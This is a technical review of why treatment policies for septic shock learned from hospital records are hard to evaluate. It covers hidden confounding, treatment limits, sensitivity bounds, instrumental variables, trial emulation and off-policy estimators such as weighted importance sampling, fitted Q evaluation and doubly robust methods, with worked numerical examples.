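In the international survey *Current use of vasopressors in septic shock*, 68% of respondents preferred to adjust vasopressors to MAP and 21% to signs of organ function. They also disagreed about doses, when to add a second drug and when to stop. The survey report suggests that physicians may interpret the same evidence differently, or may agree on the evidence but adapt treatment to different patients. Only the first kind of variation is useful to a learning program, and a survey can't distinguish it from the second.

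Practice also differs between hospitals. Russell, Wellman and Walley (2018), in *Vasopressin versus norepinephrine in septic shock*, cite American research in which vasopressin use in septic shock varied from 5% to 20%, which suggests that local policy and doctors' beliefs influence the choice.

Studies of surgical patients give clearer evidence of habit. *Vasopressor use after noncardiac surgery* covered 228 hospitals in 42 countries, where the share of patients on a vasopressor infusion ranged from 0% to 18%. Adjusting for patients' condition and type of operation did not change this variation. *Inter-anesthesiologist Practice Variation in Vasopressor Administration for Intraoperative Hypotension* examined 2,146 episodes of low blood pressure during surgery. After adjustment, the probability of giving a vasopressor ranged from about 4% to 52% across anaesthesiologists.

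*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at one hospital. The local protocol told clinicians to add vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. They followed it for 98 patients (63.2%). The published percentages imply that 19 patients received vasopressin too early and 38 reached the threshold without receiving it. Another 35 started it at the threshold, so clinicians gave vasopressin to about half of the 73 patients for whom the protocol called for it, which is the kind of variation a program needs.

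Of the patients treated according to the protocol, 30.6% died in hospital, compared with 52.6% of the others. But the first group includes about 63 patients who never reached the threshold for vasopressin and correctly received none. They were probably less ill, so some of the protocol's apparent benefit comes from counting them as adherent. Adjusting for SOFA score, ventilation, heart and vascular disease and total drug support only slightly lowered the odds ratio for death among patients treated outside the protocol, from about 2.5 to 2.27 (95% interval 1.08 to 4.85). De Nadal warns that confounding by indication may remain and draws no causal conclusion.

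### A matched comparison and a trial that disagree

VASST, a randomised trial of vasopressin against norepinephrine, found no significant overall difference in mortality. At the Vancouver hospital that coordinated the trial, Russell and colleagues matched 158 patients who had received vasopressin before the trial was published to 158 who had received norepinephrine. They matched on age, sex, overall severity, several kinds of organ failure, ventilation and norepinephrine dose.

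After 28 days, 60.8% of the vasopressin patients had died, against 46.2% of the others. Even after matching, the vasopressin patients were on more norepinephrine (19.8 against 15.9 µg a minute), and more of them had neurological failure (78.5% against 69.0%) and kidney failure (81.0% against 74.7%). None of these three differences was statistically significant, but they all suggest that the vasopressin group was sicker.

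Among 93 matched pairs treated after the trial, mortality was 31.2% with vasopressin and 26.9% with norepinephrine, a difference that could be due to chance. Russell and colleagues suggest that prescribing may have changed. If doctors had earlier reserved vasopressin for patients who were getting worse in ways the matching did not account for, a program trained on the earlier records would have learned to avoid the drug.

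### Conditions for a causal reading

To infer cause and effect from such records, researchers need three conditions to hold at every step of a patient's stay. The hardest to meet is the absence of unmeasured confounding, or sequential ignorability. Among patients with the same charted history, the choice of treatment must not depend on anything else that affects what happens next. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) argue that observational data almost always violate this condition when nobody knows exactly how the decision-makers chose. Clinicians learn from looking at patients and talking to them, and little of what they learn this way is recorded as data.

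Overlap requires that clinicians sometimes gave the recommended treatment to patients with the same history:

π_b(a | h) > 0 wherever π(a | h) > 0

Here π_b is the behaviour policy, π is the new policy and h is the history so far. A probability just above zero satisfies the formula but leaves almost no patients to learn from. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, two estimation methods disagreed even on whether a random treatment policy had a positive or negative value.

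The treatment must also be well defined, and a vasopressor level is not, because the same level can mean more norepinephrine or added vasopressin. If these have different effects, the estimated effect of the level depends on how often clinicians at the hospital studied chose each one, and may not apply at other hospitals.

There is a trade-off between the first two conditions, because adding variables to the state makes a hidden cause less likely but leaves fewer patients who are alike. Five yes-or-no variables divide patients into 32 groups, and 20 divide them into more than a million.

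*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) deals with overlap by recommending only the treatments clinicians most often chose. It models those choices with a decision tree, which sorts patients into groups that clinicians treated similarly. Doctors can read the tree and look for missing reasons for treatment. If there are none, the remaining variation within a group reflects differences in practice. For sepsis, the resulting policies had a higher average estimated value than current practice, but that estimate still assumes that no hidden cause affects both treatment and outcome.

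### Estimating the behaviour policy

A record shows which dose the clinician gave, but not how likely the clinician was to give another. Researchers estimate those probabilities by training a model to predict treatment from the patient's charted state. The model has to be well calibrated, meaning that in cases where it assigns a treatment a 20% probability, clinicians chose that treatment about 20% of the time.

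Many evaluation methods divide by this probability at each step, so errors multiply across steps. If the true probability is 20% and the model's estimate is 10%, a patient counts for twice as much as they should. The same error at four steps makes the patient count for 16 times as much as they should.

In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that in a simple navigation task with 15 steps, an average error of only 0.06 in the probabilities could shift a policy's estimated value by more than 50%. They then compared models of clinicians' choices among the usual 25 treatments for sepsis. The table gives the distance between each model's probabilities and the mix of treatments that similar patients received, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different.

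| SOFA score | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.213 | 0.129 |
| 5–9 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| 10–13 | 0.399 | 0.210 |
| 14–23 | 0.426 | 0.199 |

The neural network was sometimes confident and wrong, and it did worst for the sickest patients, who were the smallest group. The comparison may favour the nearest-neighbour model, because the team also used nearest neighbours to define the correct answer. In a separate test that avoided this problem, the team learned clinicians' behaviour from half of the patients, estimated its value from the other half and compared the estimate with the returns those clinicians had achieved. With weighted importance sampling, the mean squared error was 2.48 for nearest neighbours and 4.04 for the neural network. With a doubly robust method, the two models' errors were nearly equal, because predicted returns dominated the estimate.

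Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the probabilities from the same data used for the evaluation often gives a smaller error than using the true ones. If a fair coin decides the treatment of 100 patients, 60 may receive the drug by luck. Dividing by the observed 60% instead of the true 50% corrects for the excess. Researchers can also correct the weights afterwards. In *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this cut the average error from 2.99 to 0.71 on a standard set of control tasks, none of them medical.

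None of this removes confounding. In the example of 200 patients, a model without severity as an input gives every patient a 50% probability of a high dose. The model is perfectly calibrated, since exactly half of the patients received a high dose, but the comparison is still 42% against 18%.

### Limits on treatment

Decisions near the end of life can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A doctor and a family may agree to continue the current treatment but not increase it. The patient then stays on a low dose and usually dies, for reasons that have little to do with the dose.

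Suppose that 100 patients have the same charted state. Twenty of them have such a limit, all receive a low dose, and 18 die. Clinicians give half of the other 80 a high dose and half a low dose, and 40% of each group die. Mortality is then 34 of 60, or 57%, at the low dose and 16 of 40, or 40%, at the high dose. The high dose appears to prevent 17 deaths per 100 patients, although it prevents none.

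The AI Clinician's rule for removing patients whose treatment was withdrawn covers only those who had come off vasopressors. It misses a patient whose clinicians had agreed not to raise norepinephrine above 0.10 µg/kg/min and kept it there until death. Hidden treatment limits like this one make high doses look helpful. Hidden severity has the opposite effect, but we can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

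Hospitals often record orders that limit treatment, so researchers could add these orders and their dates to the state. They can also add more of the patient's history. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, tested how much history matters in sepsis records from MIMIC-III. Measurements from one step earlier improved predictions of the next state at 13 of 17 time steps, and those from two steps earlier did so at 8 of 16. Going back three or four steps brought no detectable gain. These additions help when a hidden cause affects the recorded measurements, but they can't capture a conversation that nobody wrote down.

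### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis accepts that something is missing and asks how much it could change the result. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, limit the influence of a hidden factor u with a number Γ (gamma):

1/Γ ≤ odds(a | s, u) / odds(a | s) ≤ Γ

The odds of a treatment are the probability of giving it divided by the probability of not giving it. If Γ is 1, the hidden factor has no influence on treatment. If Γ is 2 and the chance of a high dose given the charted state is 50%, the true chance for a particular patient is between 33% and 67%.

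For the 200 patients in the first example, a simple version of this calculation gives the following ranges for mortality if everyone received the same dose.

| Γ | High dose for everyone | Low dose for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33–52% | 13–25% |
| 2 | 27–59% | 10–31% |
| 4 | 15–74% | 5–47% |

At Γ = 1.5, the high dose still looks worse. At 2, the ranges overlap, so the data no longer show which dose is better. The true Γ in this example is 4, because severely ill patients have 4 to 1 odds of getting a high dose and the average odds are 1 to 1. The correct answer, 30% for both doses, is inside the ranges at 2 and at 4, but the ranges at 4 are too wide to guide treatment.

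The problem grows quickly over a sequence of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues describe a case in which treatment has no effect and a hidden factor alone determines the outcome. Suppose that half of the patients will do well and have a 60% chance of treatment at each step, while the other half will do badly and have a 40% chance. Among patients treated at all 18 steps, those with good outcomes would outnumber the others by almost 1,500 to 1. Constant treatment would therefore appear almost perfectly effective, even with unlimited data.

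Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that the hidden factor affects only one decision. They tested their method in a simulation of sepsis with up to five steps, in which unrecorded illnesses influenced whether patients received antibiotics at the start. They measured confounding by comparing two patients with different hidden factors, so their values are higher than Kallus and Zhou's for the same situation. When the true confounding was 5, they could show that giving antibiotics was better while allowing for confounding of up to 5.6. With a simpler bound, they could no longer show this at 1.75. Assuming that only one decision is affected is plausible for a first dose of antibiotics but not for vasopressors, which clinicians adjust for days using what they see at the bedside.

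Kallus and Zhou's method allows hidden factors at every step, provided that earlier treatment does not change them. This could include a long-standing illness but not the tone of the blood vessels, which vasopressors alter. They tested the method on a random walk and a nine-square grid, with no patient data. They recommend using such bounds to decide whether to collect more data or run a trial, not to replace either.

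Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied a related method to real sepsis records. To find a plausible limit on confounding, they left out recorded variables one at a time and measured how much the odds of treatment changed. A limit of 1.42 covered 90% of the changes, and 2.48 covered 99%. They then looked for the policy with the best worst-case result under the limit. With no allowance for confounding, the policy recommended an even mix of treatments. As the limit increased, the policy recommended vasopressors for more patients and left fewer untreated or on fluids alone.

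This agrees with the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, but Bruns-Smith and Zhou say their case study is not a medical analysis. Their method does not allow for hidden factors that persist from step to step without showing up in the measurements, and a limit on treatment is such a factor. An order not to increase vasopressors can also reduce the odds of a higher dose almost to zero, far lower than a bound of 2.48 allows.

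*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) addresses the same concern during learning by penalising treatments whose estimated value depends heavily on which explanation of the hidden confounding is correct. In a sepsis simulation that hid whether patients had diabetes, this uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect diabetes confounded. More data did not reduce it. Policies learned with the penalty did better than those learned with standard offline methods, especially when confounding was strong.

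### Replaying individual patients

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, estimate what would have happened to a particular patient under another treatment. Their model treats the next state as the result of known probabilities plus luck:

next state = the state j with the largest value of log P(j | s, a) + g_j

The g terms are random numbers drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the formula produce each state with the right probability. To replay a patient's case, the program draws values of g that fit what happened, keeps them fixed and changes the treatment.

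For example, suppose a patient's treatment gave them a 50% chance of being stable, a 30% chance of being worse and a 20% chance of dying, and that another treatment would have made these chances 60%, 30% and 10%. If the patient was stable, then under the model they would also have been stable on the other treatment, because it raises the chance of being stable relative to the chances of the other two outcomes. If the patient died, the model gives a 50% chance that they would have survived the step on the other treatment.

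Other assumptions about luck fit the same records equally well but give different answers for individual patients, so no data can test this choice. The model also takes the transition probabilities as given, so if hidden severity has distorted them, the replay will be distorted too.

Oberst and Sontag showed this in a simulator with four vital signs and three treatments. They generated 1,000 patients treated by a nearly ideal policy, hid blood glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a new policy. The new policy scored higher than the original under weighted importance sampling, a model built from the records, and the replay method, but it did worse when they ran it in the simulator.

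The replays helped find the reason. About 10% of patients had died but, according to the model, would have gone home under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one such case and found that the policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor reviewing real charts could catch a similar mistake, but only if the charts contain the missing information.

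### Hospital preference as an instrument

Another approach uses only the variation in treatment that comes from habit. It relies on an instrument, which is something that changes treatment without otherwise affecting the patient. *Effectiveness of a multidisciplinary heart failure disease management programme on 1-year mortality* uses hospital preference as its instrument and lists three conditions: the preference must strongly influence treatment, must not affect mortality directly, and must have no link to other causes of death.

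Suppose one hospital gives vasopressin to 20% of its patients with septic shock and another to 5%, and mortality is 0.3 percentage points lower at the first. Dividing 0.3 by the 15-point difference in use gives an estimated benefit of 2 points for patients who receive the drug because of where they are treated. But if the first hospital also gives antibiotics faster, and this alone lowers mortality by 1 point, the estimate is too high by almost 7 points. Hospitals that differ in their use of vasopressin may well differ in staffing, fluids and steroids too.

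Researchers have used this method for related decisions. In *Mortality after broad‐ versus narrow‐spectrum antibiotic treatment*, a nationwide study of pneumonia, hospital preference strongly predicted which antibiotics patients received, and estimated mortality was 10.0% with either type. *Inotropes and mortality in patients with cardiogenic shock*, which is closer to vasopressor dosing, used treatment preference to study drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. The instrumental-variable estimate of the hazard ratio for death within 30 days was 1.72 (1.26 to 2.35), close to the 1.81 (1.71 to 1.92) from ordinary adjustment but much less precise. The two estimates are similar either because hidden confounding was small or because it biased both.

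Neither result settles any question about vasopressors in sepsis. Hospital preference can't serve as an instrument within MIMIC, because MIMIC covers a single hospital. Researchers would need a database that covers many hospitals or identifies each patient's doctor. *Variation in Corticosteroid Prescribing Practices for Patients With Septic Shock* (Soni, Minturn and colleagues, 2025) used digital signatures to link each patient to an attending physician, and a similar link could support a study of vasopressors. Even then, a preference for starting one drug early would be an instrument only for that decision, not for a dose chosen every four hours.

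### Emulating a trial

In target trial emulation, researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to run and then imitate each part of it using patient records. The *STROBE and TARGET Checklist* for a 2026 study describes such an emulation for vasopressin, with 5,157 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU.

1. Each patient entered when their norepinephrine equivalent first reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, provided they had not yet received vasopressin.
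2. The researchers made two copies of each patient. They assigned one to start vasopressin within three hours and the other to start between three and six hours.
3. They dropped a copy as soon as the patient's real treatment departed from its assigned plan.
4. They gave more weight to the remaining copies that resembled the dropped ones, using measurements updated every hour.

A patient who starts vasopressin at five hours must have survived for five hours, so simpler comparisons make late treatment look safer than it is. Copying avoids this bias because a death before either plan requires the drug counts against both plans.

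The estimated 28-day mortality was 5.5 percentage points lower with the earlier start (95% interval 4.4 to 6.9). That interval is surprisingly narrow, given that only 943 patients followed the earlier plan and 323 the later one. With mortality of about 41%, a group of 323 would normally have a margin of error of more than 5 points by itself. The result also conflicts with the study by Sacha and colleagues, who found no significant effect of delay after adjusting for severity.

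The emulation assumes that the measured variables explain why some patients received vasopressin sooner. These variables include MAP, lactate, creatinine, SOFA score, ventilation, steroids and the doses of other vasopressors, but not whether a patient had limits on treatment. If doctors hesitated to add a drug for patients with such limits, starting earlier would look better than it is. About a third of the later group received phenylephrine, another vasopressor, during the first three hours, so not everyone in that group was simply waiting.

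Even so, the emulation relies on a much weaker assumption than a learned dosing policy does. It assumes no hidden causes for one drug over six hours, while the AI Clinician assumes none for up to 18 successive choices among 25 treatments.

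## Whether a policy can be judged without using it

Even if charts recorded every reason behind a clinician's choice, researchers would still have to estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody followed. They can reweight past patients whose treatment matched the policy, train a model to predict the policy's results, or combine the two. Over a long course of treatment, too few patients match the policy throughout for reweighting to work well, and predictions depend increasingly on the model.

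### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling gives each past patient a weight, then averages the weighted returns:

w_i = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

V_IS = (1/n) Σ_i w_i G_i

Here w_i is the weight of patient i, G_i is that patient's return, n is the number of patients and Π means "multiply over all steps". At each step, the ratio compares how likely the new policy π and the clinicians' policy π_b were to choose the treatment the patient received.

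Suppose 100 patients resemble the woman with pneumonia. Clinicians add vasopressin for such patients 20% of the time, and the new policy always adds it. Each patient who received vasopressin has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the others have zero. If 20 patients received it and 14 of them survived, the estimated survival under the policy is 5 × 14/100, or 70%.

Importance sampling is right on average but can be far off in any one dataset. If 25 patients happen to receive vasopressin and 21 survive, the estimate is 105%. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) avoids such impossible results by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

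V_WIS = Σ_i w_i G_i / Σ_i w_i

The estimate is now 84%. WIS approaches the true value as the number of patients grows, but it is biased in small samples. If only one patient has any weight, the estimate is that patient's outcome. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that this bias may also affect the confidence intervals they calculated for the AI Clinician.

When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a learned sepsis policy without dividing by the total weight, the estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. WIS, which includes this step, brought them back into range, but the team warns that such extreme results should also reduce confidence in the WIS estimates.

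Raghu and colleagues describe a stepwise form of WIS that weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point. This helps when rewards arrive throughout the stay, but it makes little difference when the only reward is survival at the end, because the weight on that reward still uses every decision.

### Eighteen decisions in a row

A 72-hour course of treatment contains 18 decisions, one every four hours. If a policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, a patient has a non-zero weight only if the clinician chose that treatment every time. The table assumes 3,400 patients with 18 decisions each, and the same independent chance at every decision that the clinician's choice matches the policy's.

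| Chance of a match at each step | Patients who match at all 18 | Number out of 3,400 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 39.7% | 1,351 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 15.0% | 510 | 6.7 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 61 | 56 |
| 70% | 0.16% | 6 | 614 |
| 60% | 0.01% | Fewer than 1 | 9,846 |

With 61 matching patients and survival of about 80%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 10 percentage points. Most of the gains developers have estimated for their policies are no larger than that. To reduce the margin to 2 points, researchers would need about 1,540 matching patients, which would require about 85,000 patients in all. The AI Clinician's test set, one of the largest in the field, was smaller than that, with 79,073 admissions.

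Matches within a stay are correlated. A patient who needs no vasopressor at 08:00 probably needs none at noon, so a policy that agrees with clinicians about such patients will often agree throughout their stay. Short stays also have fewer steps at which the policy and clinicians can disagree. If the policy had an independent 80% chance of agreeing at each step, 41% of four-step stays would match completely, compared with 1.8% of 18-step stays.

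The weights can correct for this only if the sample contains long matching stays. A matching 18-step stay counts 56 times and a matching four-step stay only 2.4 times, but without long matching stays, the estimate describes patients who left or died early. This explains why the 25 patients who carried weight in the analysis by Gottesman and colleagues had such short stays. Gottesman and colleagues also tested a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, the closest a fixed policy can get to practice. It matched only 167 of 3,855 patients, whose stays averaged 6 steps, compared with 13 for all patients.

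Softening a fixed policy prevents zero weights but recovers little information. The AI Clinician's softened policy gave the recommended treatment a 99% probability and divided the remaining 1% among the other 24 treatments. Suppose clinicians choose the recommended treatment 80% of the time and one alternative 20% of the time. A patient whose treatment matches the recommendation at all 18 steps then has a weight of about 46, and a patient whose treatment differs once has a weight of about 0.08. The roughly 276 patients who differ exactly once would together add less than 1% to the total weight.

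### Effective sample size

The number of patients in the test set therefore says little about the precision of an estimate. The effective sample size (ESS) is more informative:

ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

It equals the number of patients when all weights are the same, and approaches 1 when one patient dominates.

| Weights of five patients | Σw | Σw² | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 20 | 5.0 |
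| 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 9.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 10 | 92.2 | 1.1 |

In the last row, estimated survival is at least 96% if the first patient lived and at most 4% if that patient died.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, shows that a very large database doesn't solve the problem. In a group of 44,894 patients, the effective sample size (ESS) was 93.6, or 0.21% of the group, compared with a commonly recommended minimum of 10% cited in the study. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. In the sepsis analysis by Gottesman and colleagues, the learned policy matched the treatment of only 0.6% of the test patients, and even the policy closest to practice matched only 4%.

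Researchers can raise the ESS by restricting which treatments the policy may choose while it learns. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) did this with MIMIC-III sepsis patients and, in one comparison, reached an ESS of about 310, against 207 to 245 for four other methods. Researchers can also cap the weights. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* limits the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20. Capping stops a few patients from dominating the estimate, but the estimate no longer describes exactly the policy researchers want to evaluate.

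A precise estimate requires a high effective sample size (ESS), but a high ESS doesn't guarantee that the estimate is representative of all patients. If most of the weight falls on patients who needed little treatment, the ESS can be in the hundreds and the estimate still won't show how the policy performs in severe shock.

### Predicting a policy's results

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) needs no matching patients. It trains a network to predict the return of the new policy, by repeatedly fitting Q(s_t, a_t) to this target:

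target = r_t + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s_t+1) Q(s_t+1, a′)

The target is the reward at this step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the treatments the new policy might give there. Q-learning would use the best next treatment instead. Once the network has settled, researchers average its predictions over the patients' first states:

V_FQE = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a | s_i,1) Q(s_i,1, a)

Here s_i,1 is the first state of patient i. FQE can learn from every step in the records, including steps from patients whose clinicians later departed from the policy. If some patients started norepinephrine early and others were weaned quickly, FQE can use both groups' records to estimate the result of doing both.

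Its weakness is that it depends on the network's predictions. Where clinicians rarely gave the recommended treatment, the network extrapolates from other patients or treatments, and nothing in the records corrects it. Errors also accumulate because each target contains an earlier prediction. If the network overestimates survival by one percentage point at each of 18 steps, the estimate for the whole stay is 18 points too high.

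The result can also depend on the random seed used to start training. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) used conservative Q-learning on 16,912 MIMIC-IV stays of patients with sepsis to test several ways of giving a program medical knowledge. After a single training run, one way appeared to lower the policy's value, as estimated by FQE, and another appeared to raise it. These differences disappeared when the training was repeated with five seeds, because they were smaller than the variation between seeds.

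### Combining weights and predictions

Doubly robust estimation starts from a prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate for each patient is:

V_DR = V̂(s) + [ π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) ] × [ r − Q̂(s, a) ]

V̂(s) is the predicted value of the patient's state under the new policy. Q̂(s, a) is the predicted result of the treatment the patient received, so the last bracket is the prediction error.

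In the vasopressin example, suppose the model predicts 75% survival with the drug. That would mean 15 survivors among the 20 patients who received it, but only 14 survived. The correction is 5 × (14 − 15)/100, or −5 points, which lowers the estimate to 70%, the same as importance sampling. If the model had predicted 70%, its errors would have cancelled out and the estimate would have been 70% even with wrong weights. The method is called "doubly" robust because only the model or the weights need to be right, not both.

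If both parts are wrong, the estimate is wrong too. With a prediction of 75% and a weight of 4 instead of 5, it would be 71%. Here that is much better than the 56% that importance sampling gives with the same wrong weight, but the advantage does not always survive a long sequence of decisions. For a whole stay, the calculation runs backwards from the last step:

V_DR,t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t [ r_t + γ V_DR,t+1 − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

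Here ρ_t is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step t. These ratios still multiply across steps, so a few patients can dominate the correction. The weighted version (WDR) divides by the average weight at each step, as WIS does.

Gottesman and colleagues randomly split their sepsis patients 50 times, each time learning a policy from one part and evaluating it on the other. Under WDR, only the learned policy had estimates that fell in a fairly narrow range above the clinicians' average. Under the stepwise form of WIS, which uses no predictions, the range widened and the possible advantage disappeared. The team explains that WDR's prediction model was too optimistic, which made the WDR estimates too optimistic as well.

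| Method | What it relies on | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Clinicians' treatment probabilities | Huge variance, impossible values |
| WIS | The same probabilities | Describes the few patients who match |
| FQE | A network that predicts returns | Errors where data are scarce, which accumulate |
| Doubly robust | Either the probabilities or the predictions | Errors in both, and extreme weights |

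### Choosing between candidate policies

Researchers also need these methods to choose among candidate policies before the final evaluation. A neural network's size, learning rate and length of training all affect the policy it learns, and researchers can't test dozens of candidates on patients. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, examined how well different estimators identify good policies.

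They used a version of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator. They trained 96 policies with different settings, scored them on 10,000 simulated patients, and compared the scores with the policies' true values, which they could calculate from the simulator. They repeated this ten times. A rank correlation of 1 means a method puts all the policies in the right order, and 0 means its order is no better than chance.

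| Method | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| WIS | 0.74 |
| Simulation with a model learned from the data | 0.66 |
| WDR, using FQE's predictions | 0.64 |
| The learning program's own value estimates or training error | Below 0.3 |

WDR ranked the policies less accurately than either of the methods it combines. The policy it ranked first was sometimes more than 0.5 below the best available policy, a quarter of the scale from −1 to +1. WIS usually separated good policies from bad ones, but its scores for policies with positive true values were spread over almost the entire scale. The last row of the table shows the risk of stopping training when the program's own numbers look best.

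FQE is slow because it must train a new network for every policy. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using WIS to reduce the 96 candidates to about 24, then ranking those with FQE. This two-stage method chose policies as good as or slightly better than those chosen by FQE alone, with much less computation. With only 500 simulated patients it did worse than FQE alone, probably because WIS discarded good candidates. For every method they tested, the top five policies nearly always included one about as good as the best, which suggests that researchers should give clinicians a short list to review instead of a single policy.

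The experiment gave the estimators favourable conditions. The simulated clinicians chose treatments at random, so each treatment was equally common in every state and no hidden factor influenced the choice. The data had no missing values or measurement errors. When the simulated clinicians instead followed a nearly optimal policy, as real clinicians more closely do, the policies selected with these methods were slightly worse. FQE's high rank correlation therefore doesn't show that it would rank policies as well on hospital records. In the diabetes experiment by Frost and colleagues, it badly overrated policies when the records had coarse time steps.

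Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value also tends to overstate that value. If 96 policies were equally good and their estimates varied independently, the highest estimate would be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average, and with 500 policies it would be about 3. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the policy using one group of patients and estimating its value on another, as the AI Clinician's developers did with their second database.

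### Lower variance at the price of bias

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, tried to make evaluation steadier with a new estimator, the "dueling weight":

V_DW,t = w_t γ^t [ r_t + Q̂(s_t, a_t) − Q̄_t ]

Here w_t is the patient's weight up to step t, and Q̄_t is the discounted average of the predicted values up to that step. Doubly robust estimation subtracts the prediction from what happened next, so the correction averages zero when the predictions are accurate. The new estimator instead compares a prediction with earlier predictions, and this difference need not average zero even when every prediction is accurate.

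In sepsis records from MIMIC-III, its estimates varied less than those of the other methods. But low variance alone is easy to achieve, since an estimator that always returned 50% survival would have no variance. Yu and Huang's analysis shows only that the bias is at most the number of steps times the largest reward. Their data have hourly steps, so for a 72-hour stay that limit is 72 times the largest reward. They also propose a combination with the doubly robust method, which has less bias and slightly more variance.

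Yu and Huang's best-known result comes from the doubly robust method, not the new estimator. They learned seven policies with different rewards, used this method to estimate each policy's return, and converted the returns into mortality using a curve derived from past patients. Estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for the clinicians. The policy with the lowest estimate had a reward based on blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time, while the one with the highest used only blood pressure and lactate. The choice of reward therefore changed estimated mortality by almost 6 percentage points, nearly twice the reported improvement over clinicians.

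The policies generally gave 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians. The AI Clinician also recommended less fluid, but more vasopressor. Both systems learned from the same hospital's records, and both scored higher than its clinicians. Both could be right if they treat different patients differently, but the estimates may also be unable to distinguish more vasopressor from less. Yu and Huang also report that clinicians most often gave high doses of both treatments, but in the data used by Choi and colleagues, 84% of windows had no vasopressor. The two teams seem to have processed the same hospital's records very differently.

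### Reading a score of 9.18 against 8.60

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha, 2026) trained a duelling double network on MIMIC-III, with a penalty for departing from clinicians' practice. It used data from 18,830 patients and kept 10% of them for the final test. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death in hospital, plus smaller amounts for changes in SOFA score and lactate.

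| Method | Clinicians | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS | 8.60 | 9.18 | 0.58 |
| FQE | 17.76 | 18.42 | 0.66 |
| WDR | 17.50 | 17.80 | 0.30 |

The team concludes that the policy has a higher estimated return than clinicians and that the agreement between methods supports this finding. A reader would need to know how precise the scores are before accepting it, but the paper reports no confidence intervals or effective sample sizes. It also does not explain how the team estimated the clinicians' treatment probabilities.

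By a rough calculation, the effective sample size (ESS) would have to be about 670 of the 1,883 test patients for the margin of error on the policy's score to be below 0.58 points. With an ESS of 100, the margin would be 1.5 points. These figures are based on the final reward alone. With the study's discount factor of 0.97 and about 19 steps per patient, survival is worth 8.7 points at the start of a stay and death −8.7. Since 73.6% of patients survived, the standard deviation is about 7.6 points. Comparing the policy directly with the clinicians' on the same patients could be more precise if the two are very similar, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

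A more basic problem is that WIS and FQE give the clinicians very different scores, 8.60 and 17.76. The records already show how patients fared under their own clinicians, so all three methods should come close to the average recorded return. The gap of 9.2 points is about 16 times the gain that WIS estimates for the policy.

FQE's figure is also hard to reconcile with the outcomes. The final reward contributes about 4.1 points per patient, after allowing for deaths and discounting. Changes in SOFA and lactate would have to add 4.5 points to reach the WIS score, or 13.7 to reach the FQE score. The paper doesn't give the coefficients for these changes, so readers can't tell which is possible. WDR normally combines weights like those in WIS with predictions like those in FQE, so the three methods don't provide independent confirmation.

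Finally, readers need to check how treatments were measured, because this study may have used running fluid totals instead of the amount given in each four-hour window. Its highest fluid level, meant to contain a quarter of all non-zero volumes, begins at 6,010 mL in four hours, which is far more than most patients with sepsis receive. In the AI Clinician's data, the highest level began at 530 mL. If the study did use running totals, clinicians could not tell what the policy's fluid advice means, even from a precise estimate.

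### Checks that make an estimate credible

Researchers can test an estimator on the clinicians' own policy, because they already know its score. Gottesman and colleagues calculated that, with 21% mortality and their discount factor, the clinicians should score about 30, and their estimate matched this. The same calculation gives the score of a policy that saves every patient without changing the length of stay. An estimate above that score is plausible only if the policy would also shorten stays.

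Studies should also report the effective sample size (ESS) and describe the patients with the most weight in the estimate, including how long they stayed, how ill they were and how many received a vasopressor. A policy for septic shock needs a separate estimate for patients in shock. Fixed and random policies should be evaluated in the same way, since they have outscored clinicians before.

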